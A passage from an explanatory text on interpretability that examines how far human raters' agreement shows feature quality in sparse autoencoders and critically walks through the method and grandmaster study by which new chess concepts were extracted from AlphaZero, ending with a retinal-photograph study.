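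The conclusion is fair, but calling the mildest baseline "random" understates how much it can learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can change where that component points. The encoder can learn as well, and it determines which snippets a feature is active on, which is mostly what raters see. Keeping the encoder fixed is therefore a stricter test, and it lowered the scores, with only about 30 percent of the features above 0.7. So these scores reflect some learning, but they can't distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from one whose directions have barely moved.

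In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, yet three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the best found 43 percent. Almost all the directions they found were the most common ones. A concept that is both rare and unfamiliar may therefore be missing from the autoencoder, in which case raters would never see it.

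### Agreement that comes from the display

Raters can agree just because they usually look at the same examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes patterns in the language model BERT that look consistent but turn out to be illusory. It attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the texts researchers use, since any common collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

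For example, a direction might activate most strongly on sentences about sports results in a collection of news, but on sentences containing lists of names in a collection of novels. Five raters who saw only the news examples would agree on "sports results", and adding a sixth would only make everyone more confident in that description. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend running experiments on several datasets, and the same advice applies to measuring agreement. If each rater sees examples from a different collection and they still give the same description, their agreement is less likely to be a result of which examples they were shown.

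Raters may also agree on a correct description of a feature that isn't a good unit of the network. Bricken and colleagues found features that respond to a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word, apparently wherever it occurs. Any group of raters would agree on that description. These features puzzled the researchers, because the language model could predict what follows a single token without using the layer they were studying. In a larger autoencoder, they found many separate features for P in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. If the larger autoencoder represents the network more accurately, "the letter P" describes several of the network's features that the smaller autoencoder had combined.

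Raters' confidence can't replace a measure of their agreement, because people can feel they understand a feature and still describe it differently. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features of image models and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They measured agreement by turning the descriptions into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and averaging the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence of the six models, 3.68, and the lowest agreement, 0.433. ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, had an average confidence of 3.61 and an agreement of 0.519.

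Colin and colleagues use agreement and confidence together. When both are low, the feature is probably ambiguous. When people are confident but their descriptions don't fit the pictures, they have misread the feature. A feature that nobody has a concept for could end up in either group, depending on whether participants noticed that they were guessing. The differences in confidence are small, though. Similarity between sentences is also an imperfect measure of agreement, because two people may use "dog's ear" and "pointed shape" for the same thing.

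### A precedent from topic models

Researchers met a version of this problem before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. A topic model sorts the words in a large collection of documents into topics, each of which gives some words a high probability. The standard way to compare topic models was held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it has not seen. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) pointed out that users of topic models tend to assume the topics mean something, and tested this assumption in large user studies.

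One of the tasks was word intrusion, a precursor of the intruder task that Paulo and Belrose used. Participants saw the five most probable words of a topic, shuffled with a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another (described in Mayhew 2013, slides also titled *Reading Tea Leaves*). If the five were "violin", "flute", "cello", "concert" and "orchestra", "mortgage" would be easy to spot. If the five had no visible connection, people could only guess. The study used workers recruited online to compare three kinds of topic model.

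Chang and colleagues found that models with better held-out likelihood may have less meaningful topics. Readability and fit to the data are therefore separate properties, and a researcher who chooses a model by one may do worse on the other. The result doesn't show that the less readable topics captured real patterns beyond human understanding, because they might have been mixtures that happened to predict words well, much as a polysemantic neuron can lower a network's loss.

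### Why agreement is still worth measuring

Ratings are still useful because people often study features to oversee a model, and for that they need features they can act on. When Marks and colleagues improved a classifier by removing features unrelated to profession, a person had to recognise which features those were. A feature no one could understand would not have helped, however faithfully it represented the network. Agreement matters too, because if one reviewer reads a feature as "deception" and another reads it as "fiction", they will draw different conclusions when it activates, and at least one will be wrong about the model.

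Agreement is also a reasonable filter for noise when raters and network share most of their concepts, as in the top row of the table. Data from Colin and colleagues give this some support, though they cover only six models. Across those models, agreement between descriptions had a correlation of 0.82 with how well people could click on the place where a feature is active. The right place to click didn't depend on what other participants thought, so agreement seems to go with real understanding, at least when comparing whole models.

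The defence establishes that agreement between raters is good evidence of whether people can understand and use a feature. Agreement is evidence of whether the network relies on the feature only to the extent that networks rely on the features people understand. When the result is positive, researchers can check this by removing the feature and seeing what changes. A negative result is more of a problem, because researchers rarely study a feature after raters have rejected it.

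### What happens when ratings choose the method

Ratings can do more damage when researchers use them to choose a method than when they use them to discard a single feature. Suppose two autoencoders each have 1,000 features. The first has 800 good features with familiar concepts and 200 junk features. The second has 700 good features with familiar concepts, 250 good features with unfamiliar ones, and 50 junk features. Raters accept 80 percent of the good features with familiar concepts and 20 percent of everything else. The first autoencoder gets 640 + 40 = 680 acceptances, and the second gets 560 + 50 + 10 = 620. The first scores higher, although it has 150 fewer good features and four times as much junk.

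A developer who keeps adjusting a design to raise this score will repeatedly trade unfamiliar concepts for familiar ones, even without intending to, because each trade looks like progress. The final features may then seem to show that the network thinks much as people do, but part of that resemblance would come from the selection. Automated raters don't remove this bias if researchers choose them for their agreement with people.

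Measures that don't involve raters can also be judged by whether they match human judgement. Bricken and colleagues tried to evaluate autoencoders by information alone, on the idea that the best decomposition needs the least total information to describe the autoencoder and the data. They dropped this measure because it generally didn't track how interpretable the features seemed or how sparse their activations were. Instead they relied on several signs, including whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection. They may well have been right, since some of the runs that did well on the information measure had hundreds of features active at a time. But a measure that diverged from human judgement because it favoured real, unfamiliar concepts would have failed the same check.

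## How new chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

When people choose which features to keep, unfamiliar concepts are among the most likely to be discarded. Schut and colleagues therefore did not involve people in the selection until the end. They derived candidate concepts from AlphaZero's choices, tested whether a weaker copy of AlphaZero could learn them, and compared them with activations from human games. Grandmasters were shown only the remaining concepts, in the form of chess positions to solve.

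Schut and colleagues started from a decision, AlphaZero's preference for one line of play over another, and looked for a direction in activation space that could account for it. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers break down a layer's activations in general and then have to find out which features matter.

### Positions on which two versions disagree

The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, 75 Elo points apart. From AlphaZero's games, they kept the positions in which the two policies preferred different moves. In these positions the stronger version may be using something it learned late, which is unlikely to be a basic idea such as the value of a rook. A 75-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61 percent by the standard formula, although *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), the study's preprint, gives 68 percent.

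Two networks can also choose different moves because the moves are equally good, as separately trained copies of AlphaZero did in the Ruy Lopez. Explaining these differences doesn't require a concept, so the next step has to remove them.

### Lines that AlphaZero chose and lines it rejected

In each position, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero's tree search selected with lines the search had valued less or visited less often. They ran the network on every position in each line, so a line of ten positions gives ten activation vectors.

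Schut and colleagues distinguish static concepts, which can appear in a single position, from dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions. In their driving example, being on the highway is static and accelerating is dynamic. Their search for new concepts covers only dynamic ones.

The researchers see three possible reasons why AlphaZero might prefer a line: it increases something desirable, such as piece activity; it avoids something undesirable, such as losing a piece; or the choice is arbitrary because the lines are about equally good. To exclude arbitrary choices, they ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts. For lines that avoid something, they reversed the inequalities in the optimisation problem below. But changing the sign of every weight turns a vector that scores the chosen line lower at every step into one that scores it higher, so the mathematics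 alone can't distinguish a plan to activate the pieces from a plan to avoid passive ones.

Comparing AlphaZero's plan with only one rejected line would leave many possible concept vectors, so the researchers also used lines that branch off later, after one or more moves of the plan. They hoped these extra comparisons would reduce noise and make each vector less likely to mix several concepts.

### The optimisation problem

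Write **z**⁺ₜ for the activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for those at step *t* of the rejected line that branches off at step *j*. The concept vector **v** has one weight for each activation in the layer. Multiplying weights by activations and adding up the results gives a position's concept score, **v**·**z**. The problem is then:

Minimise ‖**v**‖₁

such that **v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every *t* and *j*

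The optimisation minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values. As in a sparse autoencoder, keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero. It stands in for the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. Because the problem is convex, a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

As printed, however, the problem has a useless solution in which every weight is zero. Every position then scores zero, all the inequalities hold because 0 ≥ 0, and the sum of the weights is as small as it can be. Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article states a condition that excludes this solution. The vectors that Schut and colleagues used were clearly not zero, so their program must have done something more than the printed formula.

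Lomasov and colleagues adapted the method to their searchless network, and their formula has the same gap. It adds the sum of the weights, multiplied by a constant, to the average amount by which the vector misorders pairs of positions. The zero vector gives a total of zero, the lowest possible. In practice, a program that improves the weights gradually may stop before it reaches zero, and the direction it has found may still be useful.

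The usual remedy is to require the chosen line to score higher by at least a fixed margin. The size of the margin doesn't matter, because doubling it only doubles the weights. The following example assumes a margin of 1, though Schut and colleagues may not have used one.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and each line has two steps:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
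| Step 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Step 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |

For a vector (*a*, *b*), the conditions are 4*a* + 3*b* ≥ 1 and 2*a* − *b* ≥ 1. With step 1 alone, either neuron would be enough by itself, since (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.33) both meet the condition. The solution is (0.25, 0) because its weights have the smallest sum. The shortest vector that meets the condition is (0.16, 0.12), but its weights add up to 0.28.

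Step 2 rules out using the second neuron by itself, because that neuron is now more active in the rejected line. The best answer becomes (0.5, 0), which gives the chosen line a score of 2.5 against 0.5 at step 1, and 2 against 1 at step 2. Giving the second neuron any weight would increase the sum of absolute weights, because a positive *b* would require a larger *a*, while a negative *b* would let *a* shrink by only half of *b*'s absolute value.

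A concept vector for layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, has one weight for each of the layer's 16,384 activations (256 for each of the 64 squares). A ten-step line and a handful of rejected ones supply perhaps fifty inequalities for the vector to satisfy. With so many more weights than inequalities, some vector will almost always fit by accident, using no more than about fifty non-zero weights. Finding a vector is therefore no evidence of a concept, and the vector has to be tested on positions that weren't used to find it.

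### Checks on concepts that people have labelled

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on static concepts that people already know. For each concept, they used 80 percent of the labelled data to find a vector, requiring positions that show the concept to score at least as high along it as positions that don't. They then counted how often this held on the rest of the data.

At layer 19, the inequalities held on 99 percent of test cases for the presence of particular pieces, 99 or 100 percent for openings, 92 percent for strategic themes and 76 percent for the components of Stockfish's evaluation. A random direction would put about half the pairs in the right order, so the 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts is only about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

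The near-perfect figures are the least surprising, because the network's input includes which pieces are present, and an opening is usually recognisable from where the pieces stand. The result for strategic themes is better evidence that the method can find abstract concepts. All the figures could be somewhat too high, because the inequality as printed counts a tie as a success. Two positions tie if the few activations that a sparse vector uses are zero in both.

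As few as ten examples were often enough to come close to full accuracy on pieces, and results for strategic themes were similar. This is the more useful result for finding new concepts, because few examples of them are available. But people supplied the labels in these tests, so the researchers knew there was a concept to find. When AlphaZero's preference is the only label, they have to assume there is one. The method also looks for a single concept behind each plan, though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several.

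In another check, amplifying the vectors of known concepts moved AlphaZero's play towards those concepts, so at least some of the vectors affect how the network plays.

### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

To see whether a candidate concept applies beyond the position it came from, Schut and colleagues looked for prototypes. They ran the tree search on other positions and kept those in which the chosen line again scored at least as high on the concept's vector as a rejected line at every step.

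Some positions will pass the test by luck. If the steps were independent, a random direction would favour the chosen line at all five steps in one of every 32 positions, and at all ten steps in one of every 1,024. The real rate is probably higher, because successive positions in a line have most of their pieces on the same squares. The prototypes may therefore have nothing in common except passing the test.

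Inspecting a concept's prototypes doesn't always show what they have in common. In one prototype, White's bishop goes to g5 to provoke a pawn move before retreating. In another prototype of the same concept, White quietly improves the queen's position and later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is perhaps "not immediately clear what the exact commonality" is. A rater who saw only these two positions could easily have called the concept noise.

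They therefore tested whether a network could learn from the prototypes:

1. Divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose as the student the latest checkpoint (a saved earlier version of AlphaZero) whose preferred move matches the final AlphaZero's on fewer than 20 percent of the test prototypes.
3. Train the student's policy to imitate the final AlphaZero's policy on the training prototypes.
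4. Measure how often the two prefer the same move on the test prototypes.
5. Train the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, and compare.

The student has to be weak on the concept but already able to play chess, because a small set of prototypes couldn't teach it the whole game. In step 3, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum, over all moves, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives 80 percent to a queen retreat and 20 percent to a rook capture, and the student gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼, or 0.83. If training moves the student to 60 percent for the retreat and 40 percent for the capture, the divergence falls to 0.09. The retreat is now the top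 move for both, and step 4 counts only whether their top moves match.

Students trained on a concept's prototypes did better on new prototypes than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small training set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Part of that speed must come from having a teacher, since a network that learns by self-play has to discover good moves on its own.

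The comparison with random positions is essential because almost any lesson from a stronger player might help. But students trained on prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be better lessons in general, perhaps because they are harder or contain clearer plans, which may explain some of the improvement on the concept.

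An invented example shows how one could separate learning the concept from general improvement. Suppose students trained on prototypes reach 60 percent agreement on new prototypes and 45 percent on random test positions, while students trained on random positions reach 35 percent on both. Training on prototypes then gives a lead of 25 points on new prototypes, but 10 of those points could be general improvement, which leaves 15 for the concept. In the actual experiment, students trained on prototypes improved more on new prototypes than on random positions. That fits a concept-specific effect, although they may also have had more room to improve on prototypes, because the researchers had chosen students that did badly on them.

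### What the 97.6 percent means

The teachability stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to requiring less than 20 percent agreement when choosing a student. This suggests that many candidates were removed because every reasonably competent earlier version of AlphaZero already found too many of the moves in their prototypes, not because students tried to learn the concepts and failed.

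A candidate that fails for this reason may be teachable, and the figure doesn't show how many candidates failed for each reason. That breakdown is needed to estimate how often a network's concepts are hard to teach. A high failure rate among students would be evidence that many candidates were junk or very hard to learn, whereas a shortage of suitable students would mean mainly that AlphaZero had learned most of the candidates earlier in training.

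### Ranks of human and AlphaZero games

Every grandmaster may already know a concept that AlphaZero learned late and can teach to an earlier version of itself. To look for concepts that people lack, the researchers compared how AlphaZero's network represents human games with how it represents AlphaZero's own games.

The researchers took 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and ran the same network on both sets. For each set, they put a layer's activations into a table with one row per position. The rank of each table is the number of independent directions needed to build all its rows.

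| | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, about 5 percent. Two layers leading to the value output showed almost no difference: the ranks were 64 for both sets in one layer, and 86 and 88 in the other. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23. They treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts and argue that more varied positions don't explain the difference, since the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

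The argument about the input is weaker than it looks. Suppose a board has two squares, each either empty (0) or occupied (1), and a layer copies both values and adds a neuron for "both occupied". One set of games contains the positions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second set also contains (1, 1). Both sets have an input rank of 2. In the layer, the first set becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still have rank 2, but the second set also includes (1, 1, 1), which raises its rank to 3. The layer is the same for both sets, so the extra direction comes only from the position (1, 1), which the first set lacks.

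AlphaZero's games could have a higher rank for the same reason. That would be interesting, since Schut and colleagues are partly looking for unusual combinations. But 412 extra directions needn't correspond to 412 extra concepts, or to any concept a grandmaster would find new. Because of superposition, a layer can also represent more features than it has independent directions.

### The novelty score

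The researchers then scored each candidate separately. For each set of games, a standard technique called singular value decomposition gives a list of directions at right angles to one another, which together span the activations. They took the same number of directions, *k*, from each list and rebuilt the concept vector from them as closely as possible. With **v**ₕ for the version rebuilt from human games and **v**ₐ for the one rebuilt from AlphaZero's:

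Novelty = ‖**v** − **v**ₕ‖² − ‖**v** − **v**ₐ‖²

A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector more accurately than those from human games. For example, suppose **v** is (0.6, 0.8) and *k* is 1. If the direction from human games is (1, 0), the best rebuilt version is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.8² = 0.64. If the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the best rebuilt version is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

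Using the same *k* for both sets keeps the larger rank of AlphaZero's games from determining the result. Schut and colleagues tried a range of values for *k* and accepted a candidate only if its score was positive for every value. This test removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that survived the teachability stage. Of 1,000 initial candidates, 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

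The pass rate of almost three quarters is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem, because the researchers found the candidates in positions from AlphaZero's games, which gave the directions from those games an advantage from the start. A useful control would be to find concept vectors in human games by the same method and count how many pass. If many did, a positive score would be weak evidence of novelty. The criterion also sets no minimum score, so a candidate counts as novel even if AlphaZero's directions rebuild it only slightly better than directions from human games do, as long as the advantage holds for every *k*.

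### Novel to whom?

The score compares AlphaZero's encodings of two sets of games, so both halves of it come from AlphaZero's network. The human games enter only as positions the network processes, and nothing in the calculation represents what the players were thinking. Comparing these encodings may therefore be quite different from comparing AlphaZero's concepts with human ones.

The comparison can go wrong in both directions. Grandmasters may know an idea that seldom appears in their games, because it is risky or because good opponents prevent it, and the score could then count it as novel. A pattern may also arise in many human games without either player noticing it. AlphaZero's network would still respond to it, so the score could classify the concept as familiar although no person knows it. This second error would remove the kind of concept the researchers wanted.

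A concept that passes can also include known ideas. To learn what the concept behind the bishop detour means, Schut and colleagues built a graph linking it to labelled concepts, based on how strongly concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept had positive links to White's space advantage and to recapturing pieces, neither of which is new to a chess player. If the concept is new, it must be because of how or where AlphaZero combines such ideas.

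A chess blogger doubted even this in Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. The blogger pointed out that provoking the pawn move to h6 also has the more ordinary benefit of making Black's later f-pawn advance less effective. The blogger argued that people often know the relevant idea and even see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. If so, grandmasters would already know the concept but lack AlphaZero's ability to calculate.

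The method can't easily exclude this possibility, because it takes AlphaZero's choices from a tree search. If the search chooses a line because of a long forced sequence, the optimisation will still find a vector that scores that line higher. Teaching the student helps somewhat, because the researchers compare the moves that the student's policy chooses without a search. A student that improves has therefore learned to recognise something without working through every line. But it might have learned a shortcut, like the fork, for calculation that people can already do slowly.

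### What the method leaves out

The procedure assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, so that a weighted sum of them can detect it. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts in AlphaZero this way. Schut and colleagues cite similar results for other networks and regard the assumption as strong but well supported, though they accept that they may miss concepts the network represents differently.

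Castling shows how this could happen. Games often become sharper when the two kings have castled on opposite sides. Suppose a layer has one neuron for White's king and one for Black's, each 0 if the king is on the queenside and 1 if it is on the kingside. Opposite castling corresponds to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and same-side castling to (0, 0) and (1, 1). A weighted sum of the two neurons scores (1, 0) above (0, 0) only if the first weight is positive, and (0, 1) above (0, 0) only if the second is. But if both weights are positive, (1, 1) scores highest, so no weighted sum can separate the two cases, although the layer contains all the information needed to do so. A later layer could compute the distinction and represent it as a direction, which is one reason why the choice of layer matters.

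A concept may be hard to isolate even if it has a direction. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, examined concept vectors in image networks using artificial pictures of coloured and patterned shapes. When red and triangles occurred together more often in the data, their vectors became more similar, and a class defined as striped triangles then appeared more sensitive to red. In chess, an exposed king and a queen sacrifice may also occur together often, so a vector for one could partly detect the other.

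Schut also found that vectors can depend on where in an image the concept appears. This could affect AlphaZero's concepts too, because each square has its own 256 activations and a concept vector has separate weights for each square. A vector found from an attack on one side of the board may not match the same idea on the other. The search for prototypes would then miss some good examples, and one concept could show up as several.

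Other concepts never reach the filters. Comparing chosen and rejected lines won't reveal an idea that AlphaZero relies on in every line it considers. Requiring two late versions to disagree also excludes whatever AlphaZero learned early. That makes sense if AlphaZero learns things in roughly the order people find them difficult, but a network that trains only against itself might learn an idea early that no person has had.

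Outside researchers can't test how much these choices matter in AlphaZero because its code and games are proprietary, but they can try related methods on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the idea of dynamic concepts to Leela Chess Zero. It proposes finding them with a form of sparse autoencoder, which is closer to the methods whose features raters usually evaluate.

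The teachability filter also excludes some candidates by definition, because Schut and colleagues don't count a direction as a concept if no student can learn from it. Their student is about as favourable a learner as possible, since it shares its teacher's architecture and much of its training. If it can't learn from a candidate, a grandmaster is unlikely to, so dropping that candidate is sensible in a study that aims to teach grandmasters.

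Excluding concepts that a student fails to learn is a bigger problem for someone who wants to understand why AlphaZero plays as it does. A student may fail because the vector is meaningless, but also because there were too few prototypes or because the concept works only together with others that the student hasn't learned. In those last two cases, the final network could still rely on the concept in every game it plays.

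## Teaching people the concept as a test of it

People may be unable to learn a concept that a student version of AlphaZero can learn, since they share neither its design nor its training. A learning test checks this by comparing people's choices on new cases before and after they study examples.

A rater looks at the twenty chess positions and says whether they make sense. In a learning test, a player would instead study ten of the positions along with the program's moves, then look for the best move in the other ten. The player never has to say what the positions have in common, and passes by finding more of the right moves than before the lesson, whether or not they feel they understand the pattern. The score before the lesson is needed because a strong player will solve some of the puzzles anyway.

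Neither a prediction task nor a learning test asks people to name a feature. A prediction task tests whether they can tell when the feature is active, while a learning test measures whether the pattern helps them do a task, which is closer to the definition of a concept as a useful unit of knowledge.

### Three phases with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues ran such a test with four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. The chess blogger on Lichess names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts that had passed the teachability and novelty filters, and no two players had the same ones. For each concept they went through three phases:

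1. They solved four puzzles and summarised their thinking.
2. They saw the same four puzzles again, together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved four new puzzles for the same concept.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson. The players saw only moves, without concept labels or written explanations. Chess coaches teach in a similar way when they set puzzles on a theme. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

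| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 21 |

The journal article gives the last player's second score as 7 of 15, or 47 percent. The 15 is probably a misprint for 16, because 7 of 16 fits both the article's stated gain of 6 points and the 44 percent in the preprint. The difference hardly affects the total.

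### How much the scores can support

If the answers are independent, the 21-point gain has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 39. But the answers come from only four people, who may differ in how much they learn. Counting each grandmaster as one observation gives an average gain of 22 points and an interval of about −1 to 46. All four improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each grandmaster were equally likely to improve or get worse.

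Schut and colleagues also report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error is too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The least varied changes that fit these figures are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one, which give a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of 7. A gain of 2.7 standard errors is still significant by the usual standard if the 13 concepts can be treated as independent.

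The researchers take the eight improvements as a sign that people could learn most of the concepts. But with only four puzzles before and four after, luck strongly affects the result for any one concept. The table compares the actual counts with the counts expected if the chance of solving a puzzle either rose from 25 to 50 percent for every concept or stayed at 25 percent.

| | Concepts that rise | Unchanged | Concepts that fall |
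|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected if every concept improves | 8.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Expected if none improves | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The results are almost exactly what we would expect if the players had improved equally on all 13 concepts. So the players may have learned even the five concepts that showed no gain. But we would also expect equal improvement if they had learned something general about AlphaZero's moves and nothing about the separate concepts.

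### One concept learned and one apparently not

The best-documented success is the concept behind the bishop detour to g5, which prepares White's queen sacrifice. In the line AlphaZero calculated, Black's knight jumps to g4, which leaves White's queen open to capture. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, plus a pawn.

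The grandmaster missed both this idea and the quiet queen move in the puzzle that leads to a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. After seeing the second solution, they could list several merits of the queen move, such as keeping a black knight out of e4, but called the pawn sacrifice "not natural". In a rating study, such comments would have been the result, whereas here the result was the player's improvement from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

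That is weak evidence by itself. If a player's chance of solving each puzzle stays at 25 percent, they have about an 8 percent chance of solving none of the first four and at least two of the next four. Among 13 concepts, about one should show this pattern by luck.

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a grandmaster who apparently did not learn the concept of playing for space while behind in material. The player found the pawn move g4 in one puzzle but missed a4, a pawn move on the other side of the board, in another. Players push the g-pawn for many reasons, so finding g4 doesn't show that this player had AlphaZero's idea in mind. Missing a4 doesn't show that they lacked it either, because they might have seen the idea but judged another move stronger. The written summaries of the players' thinking could help distinguish these cases, but the researchers withheld individual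 answers for privacy.

### What else could have raised the scores

The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters had no comparison group, so we can't tell from their results whether they learned a concept or got used to AlphaZero.

After the second phase, a player knows that the obvious move is often wrong. The choice of puzzles made this likely, because the researchers kept only concepts whose prototypes an earlier AlphaZero mostly got wrong. A player who became suspicious of their first idea could therefore score higher without learning any of the concepts.

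Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, and say that its extent is unclear. They reply that top players routinely look for hidden ideas and are therefore harder to prime than weaker players. This is reasonable, but one of the four players had solved none of the first 12 puzzles. That player's routine had not led to AlphaZero's moves, so a hint about what to look for could have helped a great deal.

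They also say overthinking may have affected the scores. This could be the same effect in reverse, with a player rejecting a simple, correct move after just seeing a series of strange solutions.

Puzzles also differ in difficulty. Random assignment prevents a systematic advantage for the later puzzles, but with four per phase, one set can easily be harder than the other. Since no two grandmasters solved the same puzzles, we can't tell from the scores which puzzles were hard. This kind of luck makes the size of the gain less certain, but it's no more likely to produce a gain than a loss, and the confidence intervals account for it.

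Using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer also denies credit to a grandmaster who finds another move of equal strength. Grandmasters can score higher by learning which of several equally strong moves AlphaZero tends to choose, even if they play no better. Separately trained copies of AlphaZero differ in these choices, as their replies in the Ruy Lopez showed. The researchers ignored lines of nearly equal value when they searched for concepts, which should reduce the problem. But they compared AlphaZero's line with lines that its search had rejected, and a grandmaster may prefer a move that is not among them.

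A blogger on Lichess suspected that the players lacked only AlphaZero's ability to calculate. A real gain would count against this, since studying a dozen solutions doesn't improve anyone's calculation much. However, the solutions might have taught the players which lines to examine for longer, which would be useful but not a new concept.

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a "preliminary human study" in the abstract, and in the article they say it should count only as a proof of concept. They gave each player different concepts because they could not tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn, and the players had little time. This let them cover more concepts, but they tested each one on only one person.

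### A design that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would pair the players. One would study prototypes of concept A and the other prototypes of concept B, and both would solve puzzles for both concepts before and after the lesson. Both lessons consist of surprising moves by AlphaZero, so they should teach its general style about equally well. Suppose that players initially solve 20 percent of the puzzles for each concept, and after the lesson solve 45 percent for the concept they studied and 35 percent for the other. Of the 25-point gain on the studied concept, 15 points would come from priming, practice or a feel for AlphaZero's style, and 10 from the concept itself. The original study could have made this comparison by having the grandmasters solve one another's puzzles, although that would have taken more of their time.

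Three additions would deal with the remaining problems:

- Half the players solve one set of puzzles before the lesson and another set afterwards, and the other half solve them in the opposite order. Differences in difficulty then cancel out.
- Some puzzles look like the prototypes, but the natural move is best. A player who has only learned to distrust natural moves will do worse on these, while someone who has learned when the idea applies will not.
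- A different strong engine judges how much each chosen move gives away, so that a good alternative to AlphaZero's move earns full marks.

Such an experiment would need many more answers. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 35 and 45 percent requires about 370 independent answers per condition, or about 31 players if each solves 12 new puzzles per condition. Few people play at the level of the original four, and Schut and colleagues suspect that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge can learn concepts like these. They add that weaker players may need a different kind of teaching, so the results of a larger study might depend as much on the teaching as on the concept.

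### Telling male from female eyes

A study of the human retina avoids one of these difficulties because its correct answers don't come from a model. Doctors photograph the back of the eye to look for disease. Ophthalmologists can't tell from such a photograph whether the patient is male or female, but neural networks can. Given one photograph of a male eye and one of a female eye, a network trained on almost 1.8 million photographs rates the male one as more likely to be male about 97 percent of the time.

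Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what the difference is and teach it to people. They trained their own network on far fewer photographs, and it made this comparison correctly 66 percent of the time on one collection and 73 percent on another. They then looked at maps of the image areas that most influenced the network, and at photographs altered to shift its output toward male or female. The altered images suggested that male eyes have more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

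The researchers turned these impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses and tested them on 100 new photographs, where nine held up. Five of the nine held up again on another 400 photographs. On average, male eyes have a greater total vessel length, more vessel branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quadrant of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

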